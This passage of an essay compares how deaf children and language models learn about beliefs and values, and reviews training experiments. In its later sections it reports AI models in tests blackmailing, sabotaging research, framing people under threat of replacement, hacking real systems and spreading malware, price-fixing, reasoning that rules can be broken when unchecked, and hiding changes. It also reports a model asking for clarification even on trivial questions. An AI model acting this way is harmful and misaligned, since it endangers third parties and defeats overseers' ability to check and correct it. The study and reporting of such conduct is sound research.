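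*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on how one defines "meaning". The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model trained only on text has no direct link to Venus, but it may capture the difference in sense. This seems right, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "meaning".

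### A working grasp of language

LaCroix also concedes that nothing in his arguments requires more than "mere functional understanding" to solve certain alignment problems that arise from missing information. A system has this kind of understanding if it responds to language appropriately, whatever happens inside it. This concession matters more than the dispute over meaning. He doesn't say which problems he means, but the number-guessing game is surely one, since the guesser only has to pick seven on receiving the word "seven" to win.

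His economic argument needs no more than this. It is about getting information to the party who will act on it, so the octopus's lack of understanding matters only if it leads to the wrong action. Whether models respond appropriately to what people mean, including what they leave unsaid, is therefore an empirical question.

Language models do very well on stories about intentions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All of them correctly explained why characters lied, joked, pretended, told white lies or misunderstood one another. The few errors involved sarcasm and double bluffs, and GPT-5 made none. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen has just spilled flour everywhere when his father comes in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but wrongly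 decided that the father had not yet noticed the flour.

Games test whether a model can act on what it expects someone else to do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer, played by a computer program that adapted to the player, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it outperformed 184 people and adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent.

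The models had to learn both games from written instructions. In the second game, the researchers replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with arbitrary letters, so the models could not rely only on familiar phrases. This is some evidence that a model can follow instructions about something new, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not do. Following such instructions is much simpler than interpreting a vague request from an employer whose wishes keep changing.

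However, a high score in such games does not prove that a model understands its opponent. Three other models earned more in the employee game when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before each move. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance, yet DeepSeek and Gemini also earned much more than before. Groups that switched choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by getting the models to vary their play.

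Some models can also identify what a person knows without using this to predict what the person will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. For example, a model might recognize that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on predicting behavior to 63.2%.

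Many of the deaf children in the moldy bread study similarly knew what Ben had not seen but did not use that knowledge when they judged him. Llama also scored only 26.2% on evaluating characters' actions. Showing it an answered example raised its score for predicting behavior to 66.0% but lowered its score for evaluating actions to 14.0%. Improving a model's predictions of behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that it will judge actions better. Much stronger models exist, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even leading models do not always behave in line with their verbal predictions about other people.

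### Altered stories

Language models' early successes on false-belief tasks looked less impressive once researchers changed the stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-olds do. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person believed the bag held chocolate.

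De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with similar changes, in case newer models had been trained on Ullman's. The models handled most of them, but only GPT-5 earned even partial credit when a container was transparent, and all of them failed when an object lay in plain view. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look for it on the chest. The researchers think he would see where it is. Their view is open to dispute, since Adu might well glance at the chest first, and the study did not test people on these stories.

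De Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores that show a clearer bias. Hyunwoo Kim and others published these scores in 2025 for reworded versions of Sally's story. The character has a false belief in some versions and a true one in others. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before answering.

| Model | False belief, % correct | True belief, % correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
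| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect at false beliefs, but its average did not improve. It had mostly become more likely to answer as if the character was mistaken. A test of false beliefs alone would have made this look like great progress. o1 did improve with more effort, because it got better at true beliefs while staying almost perfect at false ones. These models are old, and newer ones may not have the same bias. An assistant that did have it might treat a well-informed user as confused.

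### False beliefs from text alone

Models such as GPT-5 are poor evidence about what text alone can teach, because their developers also train them in several other ways and do not publish the details. Researchers who study this question usually choose simpler models. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, and later studies have tended to follow its example.

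The researchers wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or after he has left. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers checked whether GPT-3 gave "box" or "basket" the higher probability. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

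Of the 1,156 people who each read one story, the researchers excluded 543, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. The remaining people were right 82.7% of the time, more often than GPT-3. Without these exclusions, 73.1% of those who named one of the two places were right, slightly below GPT-3. Whether Sean had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after the researchers took GPT-3's probabilities into account, so something besides the patterns GPT-3 had learned was affecting how people answered.

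This version of GPT-3 had also received extra training in following instructions. When the models had to produce the missing word themselves, this version got 73.4% right and the largest version without the extra training got 60.4%. The second figure better estimates what GPT-3 had learned from text alone.

In a follow-up, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same stories to 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was again 74.5%. Larger models tended to do better, but none matched the human score.

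The follow-up also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the last sentence said where a character "thinks" it is than when it said where the character looks for it. People often say "she thinks" when they suspect that she is wrong, so a reader could pick up this hint from text. The effect was about as large in people as in the typical model, so patterns in language could account for it. They did not account for how strongly people respond to what a character has seen.

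Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested models at different points in training. In one of their stories, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The largest model they studied, OLMo 2 13B, generally learned to say where the wine was before it learned to say where David thought it was. Answering correctly about beliefs required both a large model and a great deal of training text. Models from another family, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance regardless of size.

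Even this late success depended on wording. Before its extra training, OLMo 2 13B did well on false beliefs only when the last sentence included "thinks", and it did worse than chance when that sentence instead described David looking for the wine. It also tended to place the wine in the garage when asked where Marta thinks it is, even though she had moved it herself. The model seems to have learned partly that "thinks" signals a mistake, without always tracking who is mistaken.

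*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 needed about 25 times as much training to do better than chance on false beliefs as it needed for grammar. Jill and Peter de Villiers would expect this order if children need grammar to understand false beliefs. But the paper looked at grammar in general rather than complements, and learning grammar first does not show that it helped with false beliefs.

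Some evidence suggests that models do more than react to single words. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and others examined the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. From this activity, the researchers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. A model that represents both has the information it needs to answer correctly, though this alone does not show that the model uses that information.

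### What this can show about children

A model that learned to handle false beliefs from text alone would support the conversation account in one respect, by showing that language contains enough information to learn about beliefs without shared attention, a body or an inborn ability to understand minds. The results so far show this only in part, because the models learned something about beliefs from text but were less accurate than people.

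But a model's success would not show that children learn this way. According to Trott and colleagues, children hear roughly 3 to 11 million words a year, while GPT-3 had been trained on more than 200 billion. Even at 11 million words a year, a child would need about 18,000 years to hear that many. A better learner might need far less text, and the human brain has about 850 times as many connections as GPT-3 had adjustable numbers. Nobody yet knows whether a model could learn about beliefs from the amount of language a child hears.

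The content differs too. The text that models learn from includes descriptions of the tests, and some of the models that de Haan and colleagues tested produced answers that identified the task as a classic false-belief task. People who already understand minds also wrote nearly all of this text, so a model could learn to imitate their conclusions by a different process from the one people used to reach them.

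A model's failure would not count strongly against the conversation account either. In conversation, someone notices that a child is confused and tries again, whereas a model in its first stage of training only predicts text that people wrote for others, which cannot be adjusted in response to the model's mistakes. The parents of twins spoke differently to their deaf and hearing children, which suggests that how people adapt to a particular listener may matter as much as how many words they use.

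### Whether any result could count against LaCroix

LaCroix writes that if a future model showed real understanding of language and brought us closer to aligned AI, this would be further evidence for his claim. Models with excellent language but bad values would not refute it, because he never said that language was enough.

This is legitimate, because a system that has language cannot refute LaCroix's claim that language is necessary, just as a late signer cannot. But for the same reason, success with a language model would be very weak support for the claim. Suppose that 95% of the AI systems that developers try to align use language. Then all successes would involve language-using systems if language were necessary, and 95% would if language made no difference. One success with such a system would therefore favor the claim by a ratio of only 100 to 95. The 95% is invented, but any high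 figure gives a similar result.

Current models could undermine his claim more than he allows. If their output is meaningless and they have no language in his sense, then a current model that became robustly aligned would be a counterexample. He could avoid this by accepting that a functional grasp of language is enough, but then models may already have much of the language he requires, and he would lose his main reason for pessimism about them. He could also reasonably say that a functional grasp is enough only for simple values, but he would need to define "simple", "robust" and the deeper kind of understanding in advance. Otherwise, someone could judge whether a model has real language by whether it turns out to be aligned, which would make the claim true by definition.

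LaCroix also suggests that alignment may be impossible for sufficiently complex systems if language is "AI-complete", meaning that building a system with language is as hard as building one with general human-level intelligence. This does not follow. If the two are equally hard because each requires the other, any system with human-level intelligence would also have language. The most capable systems, which worry people most, would then meet his condition.

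A system with no words would be a cleaner test. Suppose a robot learned to look after a household only by watching people and receiving rewards, and then protected what the family cared about in situations nobody had shown it. Nobody could attribute this behavior to a hidden grasp of language. If the robot kept acting on those values when the stakes were high, LaCroix would have to give up the claim that language is necessary, at least for machines.

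## Teaching AI systems values by reward, example and written principle

Experiments with language models can show how much an explanation adds to reward and example. A developer can give two copies of a model the same examples of good conduct, explain the examples to only one of them, and compare how the copies behave, which nobody could do with children. These experiments can't replace a test on a system with no words, because even the examples that developers train language models on are text.

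### Ratings, behavior and written principles

The most established way to teach a model values uses human ratings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model to give any answer a score. In the standard formula, the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

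probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. For tasks such as programming, an automatic test can supply the score instead. Either way, training rewards only what the rater or the test can detect, so a good bluff earns the same score as an honest answer if the rater can't tell them apart.

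Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. The learner considers various goals and calculates how likely a roughly sensible person with each goal would be to behave as observed. A woman who walks past two cafés to reach a third probably prefers the third. But she may be avoiding someone in the first two, which illustrates LaCroix's objection that many motives fit the same behavior. The learner also has to allow for mistakes, or it will infer that people who lock themselves out wanted to be outside.

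Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the differences between these documents to two ideas about how to teach a model. OpenAI's approach leans more toward clear rules, and Anthropic's toward values and judgment that a model can apply in context.

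A written principle has no effect until developers use it in training. They can have a model draft an answer, compare it with the relevant principle and rewrite it, then train the model on the rewritten version. They can also train a model on articles and stories about the principles, since it learned most of what it knows from such text.

### A lost purse

Suppose a learner sees people return lost purses on a busy street. It could infer a rule to return lost property, or a rule to return it only when somebody is watching. Under both rules, people will return purses in public, so if the learner starts out thinking the rules equally likely, it will still think so after seeing a thousand such returns.

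Then someone remarks that she would have given the purse back even if nobody had been there. Suppose people are 19 times as likely to say this if the first rule is the real one. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its old odds by that ratio, so even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

Seeing someone's private behavior once could be just as informative. Suppose people who follow the first rule return a purse 95% of the time when they think they are alone, and people who follow the second do so 5% of the time. Seeing one private return would also multiply the odds in favor of the first rule by 19, so the learner doesn't need language here, although it is efficient.

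In practice the advantage of language can be large, because private behavior is hard to see and one sentence can cover many cases. Suppose there are ten possible excuses for keeping a lost purse, such as that the owner is rich or the sum is small, and a community might accept any combination of them. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A learner could find the right one from ten well-chosen observations, one for each excuse, but might wait years to make them. If the community accepts none of the excuses, someone could teach the learner that rule just by saying "Always give it back."

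But a remark is easier to fake than a private return, and someone who keeps purses when alone has good reason to lie. If such people made the woman's remark half as often as honest people do, it would only double the odds, raising the probability to 67% instead of 95%.

Neither the remark nor the private return makes the learner care about other people's purses. A thief could work out the same 95% and conclude only that he can safely leave his own bag in this town.

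The same ambiguity arises when a developer tries to change what the learner wants. If the learner earns a reward for returning lost purses, but only where somebody can check, an honest learner and one that is honest only when observed would earn the same rewards. What the learner does when nobody can check will therefore depend on something other than the rewards.

### One set of examples, two values

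Li and colleagues tested whether an explanation can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. The examples were statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the preferred cheeses are cheap, because they are American, or for no further reason. The researchers first trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of documents. One set explained the preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same cheese examples.

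Afterward, the copies applied different values to other subjects. The first preferred cheaper art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had less effect without the cheese examples. This closely resembles the case of the purse, since the examples fit more than one value and the explanation determined which one was learned. But the copies only had to express preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would act on them when that meant giving something up.

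A more demanding test put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model encounters information that the company may replace it and that it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Li and colleagues wrote principles for such situations, including an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained some models on documents about these principles and then on simple conversations in which an AI followed them. They trained other models only on the conversations, with the AI's reasoning included.

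| Model | Harmful actions without this training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither set of conversations involved email or tools, so the models had to apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar situation. With enough conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The documents mainly reduced the number of conversations with reasoning that it needed, by a factor of about ten. As with the purse, explanation greatly reduced the evidence needed but wasn't essential, although those conversations also contained some explanation.

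More detailed rules can provide some of the benefits of giving reasons. Li and colleagues wrote two longer versions of a set of five rules, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other dividing each rule into many narrower ones. Models trained on either version did less harm than models trained on the original rules. Explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the original rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations.

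### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 records of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the average rate of harmful choices fell only from 22% to 15%. The training worked even less well when they selected the records with a scoring model of the kind developers use with human ratings.

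The researchers then produced records in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values before doing the right thing. They made another set in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who did. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training material | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
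| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much practice at resisting temptation, and the model trained this way also did better on a broader test of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

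These results are good evidence that models learn more from explained conduct than from conduct alone, but they don't show exactly why. To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers instructed the AI in the records to be transparent and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The AI in the records may therefore have been more careful in other ways too.

Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that the original model behaved so badly because most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. In a job with tools and emails, it fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%,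 although the stories weren't about blackmail. If this explanation is right, models pick up something like values from a culture's stories, including some their developers don't want.

### Reciting values and acting on them

A model, like a child, can learn to state a principle without following it. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits by training it on invented documents that described Gemini as having them. Early versions of the model could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioral tests. The document that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when to set them aside, though the researchers didn't test whether this was why it worked best.

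Training on example conversations worked more consistently, but it could teach the wrong lesson. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but after training on them the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But the models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions that asked "what do you think". A child might likewise distinguish what her family believes from what she believes.

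OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. A third model got no such documents. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. But in more realistic tests, where the models carried out tasks, their scores did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the one trained on the good examples.

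This result conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems. OpenAI deliberately left out any later safety training, whereas Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conduct. OpenAI's documents also described AIs making choices in particular scenarios, not the principles the model itself was supposed to follow. Perhaps explanations help mainly when a model is then trained on examples of what they explain. The cheese experiment is consistent with this, since the documents had less effect on their own.

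### Fluent models that did harm

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, in which they had to find a hidden piece of information, but a mistake in the setup let them reach the real internet.

One model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target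 was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

In a business test from the same assessment, the model Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices with competitors and acted on them, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. A model's stated values are therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

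Anthropic then simulated a similar security test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are hard to interpret because the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior, and the models were correct when they said it wasn't real.

The researchers could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's self-serving reasoning, but they found milder forms of it in roughly 2–3% of the model's training episodes. In 42% of those episodes, the model argued that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes a scenario that could produce this pattern, in which a model learns most of the values its developers wrote down, along with exceptions that earn it more reward. However, Anthropic found that this reasoning didn't become more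 common during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned it directly from the rewards.

Fixing one kind of misconduct may also leave others in place. After reporting progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic described other simulated jobs in which AI agents altered records or hid a change to a program.

### Whether words or social rewards make people care

These experiments can show which kinds of training change a model's behavior, but not how people come to care about a value. Beren Millidge and Steven Byrnes, who both draw on neuroscience to think about AI, disagree about how much that process depends on language.

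Millidge thinks that human values are largely linguistic. He suggests that people pick up concepts such as honesty and loyalty from the talk around them, much as a language model learns from text. They learn that "honest" goes with "good" and "thief" with "bad", and other people reward them for acting accordingly, until the concepts themselves feel rewarding. Hunger and pain give comfortable people little guidance in most decisions, so they ask what they should do and take the answer from their culture. Millidge presents this as speculation. It would explain why a conversation or a book can change someone's values, and why propaganda can work just by repeating two ideas together.

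If values literally consisted of words, people who grew up without a language would have hardly any values. D'Estrella's shame at his theft is evidence against that, as far as a memory can be. But Millidge has clarified that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in general, which language shapes and which mostly correspond to words. People without a language could have some of these concepts. This makes his view more plausible, but it also means the view supports LaCroix less than it first appears to.

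Byrnes gives the main role to inborn social rewards. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes a set of innate reactions and drives that lead to compassion, norm-following and a sense of justice. He thinks people find it rewarding when a friend is happy, and when someone they like or admire approves of them. Imagining the approval brings a fainter version of the same reward. This could explain why people behave well in private. A girl alone in the kitchen may leave the cake untouched because she imagines her grandmother's approval. *Social drives 1* adds that the brain unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

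Byrnes also doubts that words have a special role, since some people find it hard to put their values into words. His view fits the histories of deaf people better than a strictly linguistic one, because a child can see a frown, or imagine one later, without language. It also fits the possibility that young children with implants showed less shame and guilt because they noticed less disapproval.

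But a child can't tell from a frown exactly which rule they have broken, so the two views can be partly combined. People could learn much of what their community values through language and come to care about it through social rewards.

How much a learner needs language to learn values also depends on which actions it already treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied simple AI learners that repeatedly chose among ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50. After each choice, the learner received a score based on people's moral judgments. Ideally, a learner penalized for stealing candy would also avoid similar wrongs it had never tried. Learners whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned faster and took fewer bad actions while learning. A deaf child probably sees that a shove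 is like a kick, because both hurt, so one scolding can teach her about both. But she may not see that an unpaid debt is like a theft until somebody explains it.

### From deaf children to machines

The clearest lesson from studies of deaf children is that researchers have to test how a model behaves when unobserved, as well as the values it states. With a model, they can rerun the same episode and change one detail, as Anthropic did. But models often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes it hard to know how they would behave outside one.

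Reasons may also help both children and AI systems learn values. Ketelaar and colleagues suspected that deaf toddlers learn how to behave but miss the explanations. Claude's improvement when its examples included reasons looks similar. However, the toddler study didn't measure how many explanations the children got, and a model may use an explanation quite differently from a child who wants her mother's approval. The resemblance is a reason to study explanations in deaf children's homes, but it is only weak evidence of what such a study would find.

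The comparison between a child without language and a language model fails mainly because they lack different things. The child still has a body that can be hurt, relatives she depends on and, if Byrnes is right, an inborn wish for approval. A language model has language but none of these, unless developers provide a substitute. Human ratings are a partial substitute, but they reward only what a rater sees, whereas a child can also feel approval she imagines. Byrnes has strong doubts about whether a drive for approval would work in a very capable machine, partly because the machine might find it easier to fool people than to please them.

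Findings about people are therefore weak evidence about machines, and vice versa, although LaCroix makes the same claim about both. Even if a deaf man became honest without a language, a machine might not be able to, because it would lack the social feelings that helped him. And even if models need explanations in words, children might not, because the explanations could be substituting for feelings that children already have.
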